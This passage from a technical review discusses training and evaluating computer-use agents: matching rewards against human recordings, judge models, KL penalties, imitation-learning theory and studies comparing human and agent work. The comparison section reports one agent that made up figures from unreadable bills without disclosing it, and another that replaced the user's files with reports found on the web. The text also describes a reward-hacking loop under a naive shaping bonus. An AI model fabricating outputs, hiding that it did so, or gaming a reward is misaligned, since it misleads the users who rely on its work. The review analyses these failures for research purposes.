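*PRO-CUA* reports a controlled comparison on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. A model with 4 billion parameters attempted training tasks, and the researchers kept the screens from its successful attempts. The agent then proposed several new actions for each screen. In one version of the experiment, a program scored these actions with Yang and colleagues' matching rule. In two others, a model judged whether each action would advance the task.

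| Source of the step reward | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.5% |
| Matching rule | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |

Matching achieved more than three-quarters of the judges' improvement. The gap of about two points is small, and each method has only one reported success rate, so chance could account for some of it. The set-up also favoured matching, because every training screen came from a successful attempt and so had a reference action.

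The agent itself produced these reference actions, so the experiment tests the harm from requiring one known route, a narrower question than whether agents should imitate people. The harm could be greater with human demonstrations, since an agent's behavior is probably closer to its own past attempts than to a person's. It could also be smaller if people choose better routes than a small model does.

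The judges' advantage grew when they could also score screens from failed attempts, where a matching rule has nothing to compare with, and success on WebVoyager rose to 42.4%. Most of the benefit of replacing the matching rule in this system seems to come from having more screens to train on, and less from treating alternatives fairly. But on Online-Mind2Web, another set of live web tasks, the matching rule did slightly better than the full judge-based method with the 4-billion-parameter model (29.9% to 28.8%) and slightly worse with an 8-billion-parameter model (26.2% to 28.2%).

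GUI-Libra's own results also show that a matching reward can improve an agent considerably, even though it punishes valid alternatives. Its 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 13.0% of AndroidWorld's live phone tasks after fine-tuning and on 25.2% after reinforcement learning with a matching reward.

### Recorded routes and live use

Scoring against recordings causes trouble in evaluation as well as in training. A 2025 survey of computer-use agents describes an early case in which success was 12% when scored against one recorded route, but 36% in live use. Such gaps can arise even when an agent makes no mistakes. If each of four screens offers two equally good actions and the agent picks between them at random, it reproduces the whole recorded route only one time in 16.

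Step-by-step scores can also overrate an agent, because each new recorded screen puts it back on the demonstrator's route, so its errors don't accumulate. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentNetBench, removes part of the unfairness to alternatives because people have listed several acceptable actions for each step. It contains 100 tasks from human recordings on Windows and Mac computers. The table compares step scores on this benchmark with success on OSWorld-Verified, a live set of desktop tasks, where agents had 15 steps.

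| Model | Step score on recordings | Live success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Scoring against human recordings and testing in live use rank the models almost identically. The one reversal involves OpenCUA-7B, and Wang and colleagues note that training on similar data gives their own models an advantage on the recordings. This is good evidence that scoring against recordings can identify the better agent, but the scores are a poor measure of how much better it is. The larger Qwen model and OpenAI's agent score six points apart on the recordings, but OpenAI's agent succeeds about six times as often in live use.

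Yang and colleagues found a similar distortion. When they trained their 3-billion-parameter model without written reasoning, its accuracy on recorded phone steps fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, but its live success rate fell by more than half, from 25.2% to 12.2%.

Listing several valid actions may not be the main reason that AgentNetBench tracks live success, since Lu and colleagues' test predicted live success well with only one reference action per step. Recorded tests can penalize valid alternatives and still rank agents correctly if they penalize every agent about equally. In terms of the theorem, $\eta$ can be large as long as it is similar across the agents a developer compares. An agent that habitually uses keyboard shortcuts would break that condition.

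### Holding the policy near its starting point

Yang and colleagues' main remedy is a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model from which its reinforcement learning began. If the KL divergence between the two is at most $\varepsilon$ on every screen, no action's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

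Small changes on each screen limit how far the agent drifts from familiar situations, so they limit $C$. They also limit the probability of valid alternatives. If the starting model gives all undemonstrated actions an average probability of $\delta$, then

$$\eta \leq \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

This makes the matching score more informative, but partly by leaving less room for valid alternatives. The penalty slows the loss of any preference for searching that the starting model had, but it doesn't reward using the search box.

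The experiments support a light penalty. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model after training with different penalty weights.

| Weight of KL penalty | Accuracy on recorded phone steps | Live success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

The live differences are small, with the best setting completing four more of the 115 AndroidWorld tasks than no penalty. The researchers' comparison of many saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models is stronger evidence. The correlation between recorded and live scores was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. Without a penalty, performance on both kinds of test also declined during training even as the matching reward kept rising.

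Another experiment used a task with only one right answer, finding a named item on a screen. The agents improved steadily, and scores on two different tests correlated at about 0.98 without any penalty. That fits the explanation that ambiguous mismatches cause the instability. But finding an item takes only one step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of errors accumulating over a long task.

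### Penalising mismatches less

If a mismatch is weak evidence of a mistake, the obvious response is to penalise it less. Yang and colleagues leave positive advantages alone and multiply negative ones by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat p,\ 1),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the agent's eight proposals that match the demonstration, and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are settings that the developer chooses. The idea is that an agent that rarely picks the demonstrated action may be choosing good alternatives, whereas an agent that nearly always picks it has probably made a mistake when it departs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, $\lambda_0$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1.5. If one proposal in eight matches, penalties fall to about 69% of their usual size. If three match, they are back to full strength.

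With this change, the model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a gain of four tasks. On a set of web tasks that the researchers ran four times, it rose from 22.2% to 24.4%. The gains are plausible but depend on tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they chose a negative $\kappa$, which reverses the rationale by easing penalties only when at least seven of the eight proposals match.

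Reducing every penalty by the same fraction worked badly. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.1% on AndroidWorld with all penalties multiplied by 0.75, and 20.0% with them multiplied by 0.9. Yang and colleagues compare these scores with 25.2% for their adaptive method, but that run has the same scores on every test as the run with a KL weight of 0.001, which apparently used full penalties. If they are the same run, the comparison shows that uniform reductions hurt but gives no evidence that adaptive ones help.

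No version of this remedy distinguishes good alternatives from bad ones. On the first calendar screen, for example, clicking the search box and clicking empty space get the same reduced penalty.

### Recording more than one route

More demonstrations reduce the ambiguity, because each additional reference action moves some probability from the unobserved $\eta$ to the measured $M$. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a phone-agent test built from older adults' requests. Annotators complete the same task in several ways. A program then identifies equivalent screens by their text and layout, and merges the routes into a graph whose nodes are screens and whose arrows are actions that people took. An agent passes if it follows arrows to the final node and then declares the task finished.

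Merging recordings into a graph can add routes that nobody recorded. Suppose one colleague finds the meeting by clicking "next week" and deletes it from a menu, while another finds it by searching and deletes it with a keyboard shortcut. Both routes pass through the screen where the meeting is open, so the graph accepts all four combinations of finding and deleting.

A graph can still reject a valid path if no annotator took it. Qwen3-VL-Plus, the best agent in Zhan and colleagues' live tests, succeeded on 76% of the live tasks but only 16% of the tasks scored with graphs. They think the graph rule may explain part of this gap, since a live agent can recover by a path outside the graph. But the two sets contain different tasks in different apps, and the graph set covers payments, travel and other services that may be harder, so the size of the effect is unknown.

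Recording the same task several times would cost fairly little. Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 recording some 22,000 tasks, or roughly 90 cents each, so ten recordings of one task would cost about $9. If one person in ten would use the search box, ten recordings have a 65% chance of including that method, but rarer methods would need many more recordings to have the same chance.

### Judging progress instead of similarity

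A judge can approve an action that nobody has recorded. In *PRO-CUA*, the judge sees the instruction, the earlier actions and a screenshot with a mark where the agent proposes to click. It predicts what the click would do, then labels the action correct or incorrect. The judge doesn't need to be very accurate, because GRPO only compares proposals for the same screen. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, but the agents trained with each judge were equally good.

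Such a judge may bring back a milder form of the problem, because it is instructed to reject an action whenever a strictly better one exists. A judge that rates searching as slower than clicking "next week" would reject Route B, as a matching rule would, but for being inefficient rather than for differing from what a demonstrator did.

The judge's instructions list wrong targets, imagined screen contents, wasted steps and lack of progress as faults, but not changes that the user never authorised. A judge's prediction of the effects of "all events" might include the cancellations sent to the whole team, but the judge has no instruction to count them against the action.

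Developers can also stop comparing individual steps with recordings once an agent is competent enough to learn from complete attempts. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts reinforcement learning with step rewards from recordings and later rewards whole tasks in live software. Valid alternatives can then earn full reward, but so can any harmful route that passes the check.

### Which remedies keep the agent human-like

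The differences between these remedies are easier to see in the calendar task than in the benchmark results. The table shows how each remedy would likely treat the first unusual action on each route, assuming that the original recording follows Route A.

| Remedy | Search box (Route B) | Interface command (Route C) | "All events" (Route D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | Smaller penalty | Smaller penalty | Smaller penalty |
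| A second recording, by someone who searches | Rewarded | Penalised | Penalised |
| A judge of progress | Rewarded unless it seems inefficient | Rewarded if the judge understands commands | Depends on whether the judge considers the team |
| Reward for the finished calendar | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |

Adding recordings is the only remedy here that rewards the search box and penalises "all events" without a judge that can assess calendar tasks. It also keeps the agent to actions that people have taken. However, the interface command stays off limits until somebody demonstrates it, even if it works well.

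Reduced penalties and the KL penalty preserve the starting model's habits. Those habits are human-like only if the model learned them from people, which is only partly true of GUI-Libra. Training with judges or outcome rewards drops human-likeness as a goal. The agent may still behave much like a person, but the reward no longer encourages it to do so.

Adding more recordings to a single careful one also raises the chance that the references include a route the agent shouldn't copy. If one colleague in 50 would cancel a meeting by deleting the whole series, a single recording has a 2% chance of containing that route, and ten recordings have an 18% chance. Someone therefore has to review the routes before they become references, which takes the same kind of judgment as evaluating individual steps.

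## Whether matching holds an agent to the demonstrator's skill

Adding recordings widens the range of actions that a matching reward accepts, but only to actions that someone has taken. An agent that matches a group of fallible people can still outperform every one of them, because the reward favours whatever most of them do, and most of them may be right even when each is often wrong. Critics who conclude that the agent can't become better than the people it copies are therefore only partly right, although the reward does give the agent no reason to do something that none of them did.

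### The most common action wins

Suppose a developer has many recordings of people in the same situation $s$, and a share $p(a \mid s)$ of them took action $a$. If the program compares the agent's action with a recording drawn at random, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$. This is a weighted average of the shares, so it can never exceed the largest share. The agent reaches that maximum by always taking the most common action. If 60% of colleagues open next week's calendar by clicking forward and 40% use the search box, an agent that copies those proportions earns $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ on average, while one that always clicks forward earns 0.60.

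Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model gives each action a probability equal to its share of the data, so a fine-tuned agent would still search 40% of the time. A matching reward instead pushes that figure towards zero, unless a KL penalty keeps the agent near its fine-tuned starting point.

An agent that always takes the demonstrators' majority action can do much better than they do. In a ten-step task where any mistake ruins the attempt, demonstrators who choose correctly 60% of the time at each step finish $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of their attempts. A fine-tuned agent that reproduces their habits perfectly also finishes 0.6%, while one that has learned the majority action at every step finishes all of them. Keeping only the successful recordings would also remove the mistakes, but the developer would need about 165 attempts to get one success.

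The same rule makes an agent worse than its demonstrators when the majority is wrong. Suppose the demonstrators always get the first nine steps right, but only 40% choose correctly at the tenth and the rest all make the same mistake. The demonstrators finish 40% of their attempts, and the agent finishes none.

The agent can learn a mistake even when most people don't make it. Suppose that on the last calendar menu, 35% of people click "this event only", 25% select the same item with the keyboard, and 40% click "all events". Although 60% chose correctly, exact matching treats the click and the keyboard selection as different actions. That makes "all events" the most common action, so the agent learns to cancel the whole series.

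An action that nobody took, such as the interface command in Route C, has a share of zero and so an expected reward of zero, however good it is.

### When imitators surpass their sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model that learns only by imitation can beat the best of the people it imitates. The analysis depends on temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples actions according to the probabilities it has learned, and near zero it almost always takes the most probable action.

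At temperature 1, a model that fits the data perfectly provably never beats its best source, because its performance is the average of its sources' performance. At low temperatures, it beats its best source exactly when always taking the most common action would. Lowering a fine-tuned agent's temperature therefore leads to the same behaviour as an unpenalised matching reward, without changing the model.

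In their theory, either of two conditions is enough for this to work. A single demonstrator may know the right action but sometimes act at random, or a group of demonstrators may each be skilled in different situations and act at random elsewhere. In both cases, the errors are spread across different actions while the correct action recurs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Consistent with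 that explanation, the moves in the stronger players' games were less varied, though the comparison involves only three datasets.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average. Most of the gain came from a few positions with much larger improvements, which fits the idea that following the majority helps by avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

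A group can improve more on its members when they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each with some true beliefs and some false ones. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On any given fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 believed many different falsehoods.

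Real people often share misconceptions, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them make. A model can still surpass its sources if people contribute more on the subjects they know. An office agent would benefit if accountants supplied most of the recordings about invoices and technicians most of those about user accounts.

Abreu and colleagues also describe a third possibility, in which a model combines facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. An agent might similarly combine one colleague's way of finding a meeting with another's way of deleting it. On a screen that appears in the recordings, a matching reward never favours an action that nobody demonstrated there. But the trained model can still produce routes that no person took, especially in unfamiliar situations.

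### Errors that build up along a route

These arguments assume that the agent learns the most common action perfectly. In practice it sometimes fails to, and one error can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much worse than its demonstrator an imitator can become. If each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, their bound is

$$L(\pi) \leq L(\pi^*) + H^2 q.$$

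Here $L(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total cost, $L(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's, $H$ is the number of steps, and $q$ is the agent's average probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator encounters.

The square comes from two effects. The probability that the agent departs at some point is at most $Hq$, because it has $H$ chances. After departing, it may face situations that no recording covers and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, up to $H$ in total. With an error rate of 1%, the extra loss is at most 1 on a ten-step task but could reach 25 on a fifty-step task. If only success or failure counts, the agent can fail at most once, so departures add at most $Hq$ to the probability of failure, or 10 percentage points for ten steps and 50 for fifty.

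*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent acts for itself, the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the developer retrains the agent on the old and new examples together. If $q$ now measures errors in the situations the agent reaches, the agent does worse than the demonstrator by at most $uHq$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Clicking forward one week too far takes one click to undo, so $u$ is small there. It is much larger for cancelling the whole series, which the demonstrator can't fully repair.

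Language-model agents have this problem too. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares agents' routes with demonstrators' and finds that the situations they face differ more as a route goes on. An agent can reach unfamiliar situations by making mistakes or by taking a different approach to the problem. To address this mismatch, the paper adapts DAgger to language models. DAgger-style training needs a demonstrator who can respond to new situations, which is easier to arrange with another model than with a person.

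In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the upper bound on an agent's loss can grow in proportion to a task's length rather than with its square, even without new input from the demonstrator. Their result requires that the demonstrator always act the same way in the same situation, and that the agent use one model for all steps and can represent the demonstrator's policy.

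The newer guarantee also requires the logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in supervised fine-tuning, which penalises a model heavily for giving a demonstrated action very low probability. Exact matching rewards correspond to a count of mismatches, for which the older, quadratic guarantee can't be improved in general. Quadratic growth also remains possible in the worst case when demonstrators vary in what they do, as people do. These results give some reason to fine-tune on demonstrations before using a matching reward.

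Accumulating errors make an imitator perform worse relative to its demonstrators, while choosing the action most of them would choose makes it perform better, and either effect can be stronger. In the chess experiment, the weakest model's games averaged 38 moves, long enough for errors to accumulate, but it still outplayed the people it had learned from.

### Human and self-taught play in Go

The best-known case of an AI system surpassing human demonstrations comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and was rewarded only for winning. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network of the same design to predict moves in human games, mostly amateur ones, and built a similar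 program around it.

The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

The figure of 49.0% also shows how much good play and human play overlap. A Go board has 361 points, yet a network trained without any human games chose the same move as professionals almost half the time. A larger version that trained for 40 days matched 51.3% of their moves. Greater strength did not steadily reduce the overlap with human play, although the difference in network size makes the two figures hard to compare.

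AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. A reward for matching professionals' moves would have discouraged those variations.

AlphaGo Zero's training includes a form of matching. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, and this search usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search results, which improve as the network does. Matching therefore limits an agent's skill when the reference it matches is fixed, such as a stored human recording.

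Starting from human data did not limit AlphaGo Master to human skill either. Master, another version of the program, learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. It later lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features that Zero lacked, so we can't tell from the match how much of the difference was due to human data.

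Go is unusually well suited to learning from results. The rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a computer can play millions of practice games without risk. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days. An agent can't practise on a company's real calendar in this way. Hu and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to help agents that use graphical interfaces find more efficient routes than the demonstrated ones, if the rewards are reliable and the exploration is safe.

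### Using demonstrations without copying the actions

Some recent methods use demonstrations to learn what counts as progress, but let the agent find its own way to make it. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, consider demonstrators who know what to do but have poor controls. A person using the study's joystick could move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, while the robot can move along all of them at once. An agent that copies the person's actions will also move along only one axis at a time.

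Their method learns a progress score $f(s)$ that depends only on the situation. A demonstrated situation that is $n$ steps from the goal gets a score of $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, so scores rise as the goal gets closer. The reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$r = f(s') - f(s).$$

Situations that no demonstrator reached are hard to score. Earlier versions of this approach gave them scores near zero, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for stretches of the agent's route that begin and end in situations where the model's score is reliable, and fill in the scores between them. Suppose the agent leaves a situation 12 steps from the goal and, four moves later, reaches one that is 4 steps from it. The method treats the three situations in between as 10, 8 and 6 steps away, so each move on the shortcut counts as two of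 the demonstrator's steps.

In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, the new method succeeded in every attempt, using only actions outside the demonstrator's range. Ordinary imitation succeeded in 12% of attempts. A method that imitates the demonstrator's sequence of situations succeeded in 51%, also using only out-of-range actions, so such actions were not enough by themselves. On a real robot arm, the new method picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for an imitator. The new method needs a clearly defined goal, which many office tasks lack.

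A person who demonstrates a calendar task with a mouse is also constrained, because the agent may be able to send commands directly. If the progress score depended on the contents of the calendar, an agent taking Route C would earn all the available progress in one step.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task's own reward and use demonstrations as guidance. Their agent sees the situations the demonstrator passed through but not the actions taken, which it works out by exploring. It then continually adjusts how much it relies on the demonstrator and on its own experience. It can depart from the demonstration when its own experience looks better.

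The agent earned up to 130% more total reward than DQN, a standard algorithm that learned without demonstrations. This figure measures how much the guidance helped and does not compare the agent with the demonstrator. A second version is for agents whose available actions differ from the demonstrator's. It searches for other ways to reach situations that both can occupy, and it learned up to 64% faster than the comparison methods.

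These two methods outperform the demonstrator for different reasons. Li and colleagues' agent can do so because a shorter route to the same goal makes faster progress. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's agent has a separate reward that can show when the demonstrator was wrong. Deng and colleagues' method, which rewards similarity first and outcomes afterwards, belongs with the second approach.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

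A developer can also add a bonus for human-like behaviour to an outcome reward. The danger is that the agent will pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with what they called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each situation a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and sets the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ at

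$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. Any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it.

The reason is that the terms cancel when the agent adds up the bonuses along a route. For a route of $H$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore affects the timing of the agent's reward but not how complete routes from the same starting point rank.

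For the calendar task, a designer could give potentials of 1, 2 and 3 to the three screens the demonstrator reached before finishing: next week's calendar, the open meeting and the delete menu. Every other screen and the end of the task would have a potential of 0. The table shows the reward for each route under this scheme and under a simpler one that adds a screen's potential to the reward each time the agent arrives there. It assumes no discounting.

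| Route | Shaping bonus at each step | Total shaping bonus | Total simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same clicks as the demonstrator) | +1, +1, +1, −3 | 0 | 6 |
| B (search box) | 0, +2, +1, −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C (interface command) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (deletes and recreates the series) | +1, +1, +1, −3, then 0 | 0 | 6 |

The simple bonus permanently favours the demonstrator's screens. It also invites reward hacking, since an agent could repeatedly open and close the delete menu and collect 5 each time, 3 for reaching the menu and 2 for returning to the open meeting. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that the potential-based form rewards improvement in the potential instead of its current level. Closing the menu would therefore subtract as much reward as opening it had added.

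Shaping can still speed up learning, because it rewards the first correct click immediately, so the agent can learn that the click was useful without finishing the task. This only works if the training algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. If GRPO uses only the total reward for each attempt, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt from the same starting point. Subtracting the group's mean then removes that amount, so shaping has no effect.

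Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to these estimates before training starts. Given the same experiences, a learner with the bonus and a learner with the adjusted starting estimates make identical updates, and they behave identically under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions. A demonstration used to set the potential therefore gives the agent a first estimate of which situations are promising, which its own experience then corrects.

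This removes the limit on the agent's skill, but also any lasting pressure to act like a human. Once the agent has learned that the interface command works, the bonus gives it no reason to keep clicking through the calendar. The bonus also gives it no reason to prefer Route A to Route D if both pass the outcome check. Li and colleagues' progress reward has nearly the same form. Without discounting, it would also give Routes A and D equal totals, because both start and end with the same calendars.

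Some human habits may survive anyway, because the guarantee applies to the best policy and training often stops before the agent finds it. The agent may also keep the route it learned first when several are equally good.

A designer who wants more than this needs a bonus that can change which policy is best, such as a permanent matching reward or the penalties some game-playing systems use for leaving human play. Suppose the human route succeeds 80% of the time and the agent's own route 90%, with a reward of 1 for success. The agent will stay on the human route only if the bonus for taking it is more than 0.1, and it will then fail 20% of the time instead of 10%. If the human route is already the best one, the same bonus doesn't lower the success rate.

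## How agents work when their routes are left free

How much a bonus for human-like routes reduces performance depends on what the agent would do without it. Researchers have recorded agents that were given a goal and chose their own route to it, sometimes alongside people doing the same tasks.

### The same stages, carried out with programs

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 recordings of people with 64 recordings of agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included checking attendance data, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. Three experienced freelancers did each task with whatever software they liked. Four agents also did each task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. All four could run code as well as click and type.

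Raw clicks and keystrokes are too detailed to compare directly, so the researchers' software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged pieces that belonged together and named each step. Next, a model paired the steps of one recording with those of another, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. The alignment score is the share of all steps in the two recordings that are paired.

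In the main text, people and agents share 83.0% of their steps and follow the same order in those steps 99.8% of the time. A breakdown in the appendix gives a lower figure for people and agents overall and shows that the result depends on which agents are included.

| Recordings compared | Steps in common |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that got to the end of the task | 84.4% |

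An agent that finished the task was about as similar to a person as another person was. Agreement was highest in engineering tasks (90.0%) and lowest in design (72.1%), where agents wrote code for the page while people browsed templates and moved things around on a canvas.

The similarity largely disappeared when the researchers divided the shared steps into smaller ones. Agents matched 34.9% of what people did with programs but only 7.1% of what people did with other software. The agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, even for visual work. For the landing page, OpenHands drew an image with Python code when it ran on GPT-4o and wrote a web page in HTML when it ran on Claude.

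How human-like an agent looks therefore depends on whether its stages or its individual clicks are compared with a person's. These agents would probably have lost little reward if they had been scored on going through the same stages as a person, but a reward for matching individual clicks, like GUI-Libra's, would have penalised most of what they did.

### Faster, cheaper and sometimes invented

On tasks where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions than the people, although typing a whole file counts as one action for an agent. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. Wang and colleagues give no costs for ChatGPT Agent or Manus.

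The agents made these savings but did worse work, with success rates 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. The cost averages include failed attempts, and the figures leave out the time someone would need to check the results.

Some of the failures would be hard to notice. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem, even in its written reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports to use instead.

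Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication, a form of reward hacking, if it rewards an agent merely for producing an output. They did not test this. An outcome check that compared the spreadsheet with the bills would not reward invented numbers, so the suggestion is more an argument against weak checks than against rewarding outcomes.

When the researchers gave the agent a description of how a person had done the billing task, it opened the bills one by one, extracted the figures and got the right answer. In another task, an agent couldn't get past the first stage, finding its files, even with a human procedure to follow. The researchers think it already knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. These are only two examples, but they suggest that demonstrations help most when an agent has chosen a bad method.

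Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its success rates and prices are out of date.

### An agent at the screen

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where human and agent behaviour differ. They labelled each recording at four levels: the operation (such as a click), its effect on the interface, the method it belongs to (such as "open" or "edit"), and the goal. To compare two recordings at one level, a program counted how often each label and each run of two or three labels occurred, then scored the similarity of the counts out of 100.

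Compared by operations, the agent scored 42.8 for similarity to sighted people, who scored 86.2 with one another. Compared by methods, the agent scored 73.5 and the people 76.8. The people became less similar to one another when compared by methods, so the agent's higher score is not explained by broader labels making everyone look alike.

The agent typed in long unbroken stretches and never dragged anything. It nearly always finished with the same goal as most people, but it often skipped steps that people took along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. The researchers counted 45 different goals in the agent's recordings and 86 in those of the sighted people, but this comparison is limited because there were eight people and only one agent.

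The recordings come from *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. Its main agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also no longer current. The agent succeeded on 78.3% of 60 everyday tasks, compared with 99.1% for sighted people. It often failed by leaving out the last step, such as clicking "Save" when exporting a document.

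The agent was also slow, averaging 325 seconds per task while sighted people averaged 92. Wang and colleagues' agents worked more than eight times as fast as people. The tasks in the two studies differ, and the slower agent had to request a new screenshot after each action, so the interface probably explains part of the difference. Even the slower agent often finished a task from the command prompt instead of opening the folder named in the instructions.

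### The same models with different interfaces

Researchers can separate the effect of the interface from that of the model by giving one model several ways to act. Bechard and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow, did this in their comparison of clicking and commands, which also covered a third interface and five other models. The platforms handle IT requests, software projects and business records. Web agents clicked through pages in a browser, tool-use agents chose from a list of ready-made operations such as "create incident", and terminal agents wrote commands, most of them requests to the platform's programming interface. The table gives success rates and average costs per task.

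| Model | Web pages | Ready-made tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 34.8%, $0.21 | 31.9%, $0.03 | 54.5%, $0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.0%, $0.20 | 23.4%, $0.01 | 46.1%, $0.04 |

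For three of the four large models, web and terminal agents succeeded about equally often, and the terminal agents' advantage was that they cost less. The two smaller models did much worse as web agents than as terminal agents.

Agents with ready-made tools did badly mainly because the tool lists were incomplete. Of the 330 tasks on the ServiceNow platform, 210 needed an operation that no tool offered. When the researchers replaced the list with a single tool that could send any request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each, so most of the terminal's advantage over the lists came from flexibility. A list of tools, like a set of demonstrations, may leave out a good action.

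Agents with similar average scores can also have different strengths. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the ServiceNow platform, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Averaged over the four large models, terminal agents were better at creating records (89% versus 67%). But they never succeeded in letting an administrator act as another user, which web agents did 95% of the time. The platform stores that setting in the browser's cookies. The terminal agent's command returned a success code but changed nothing.

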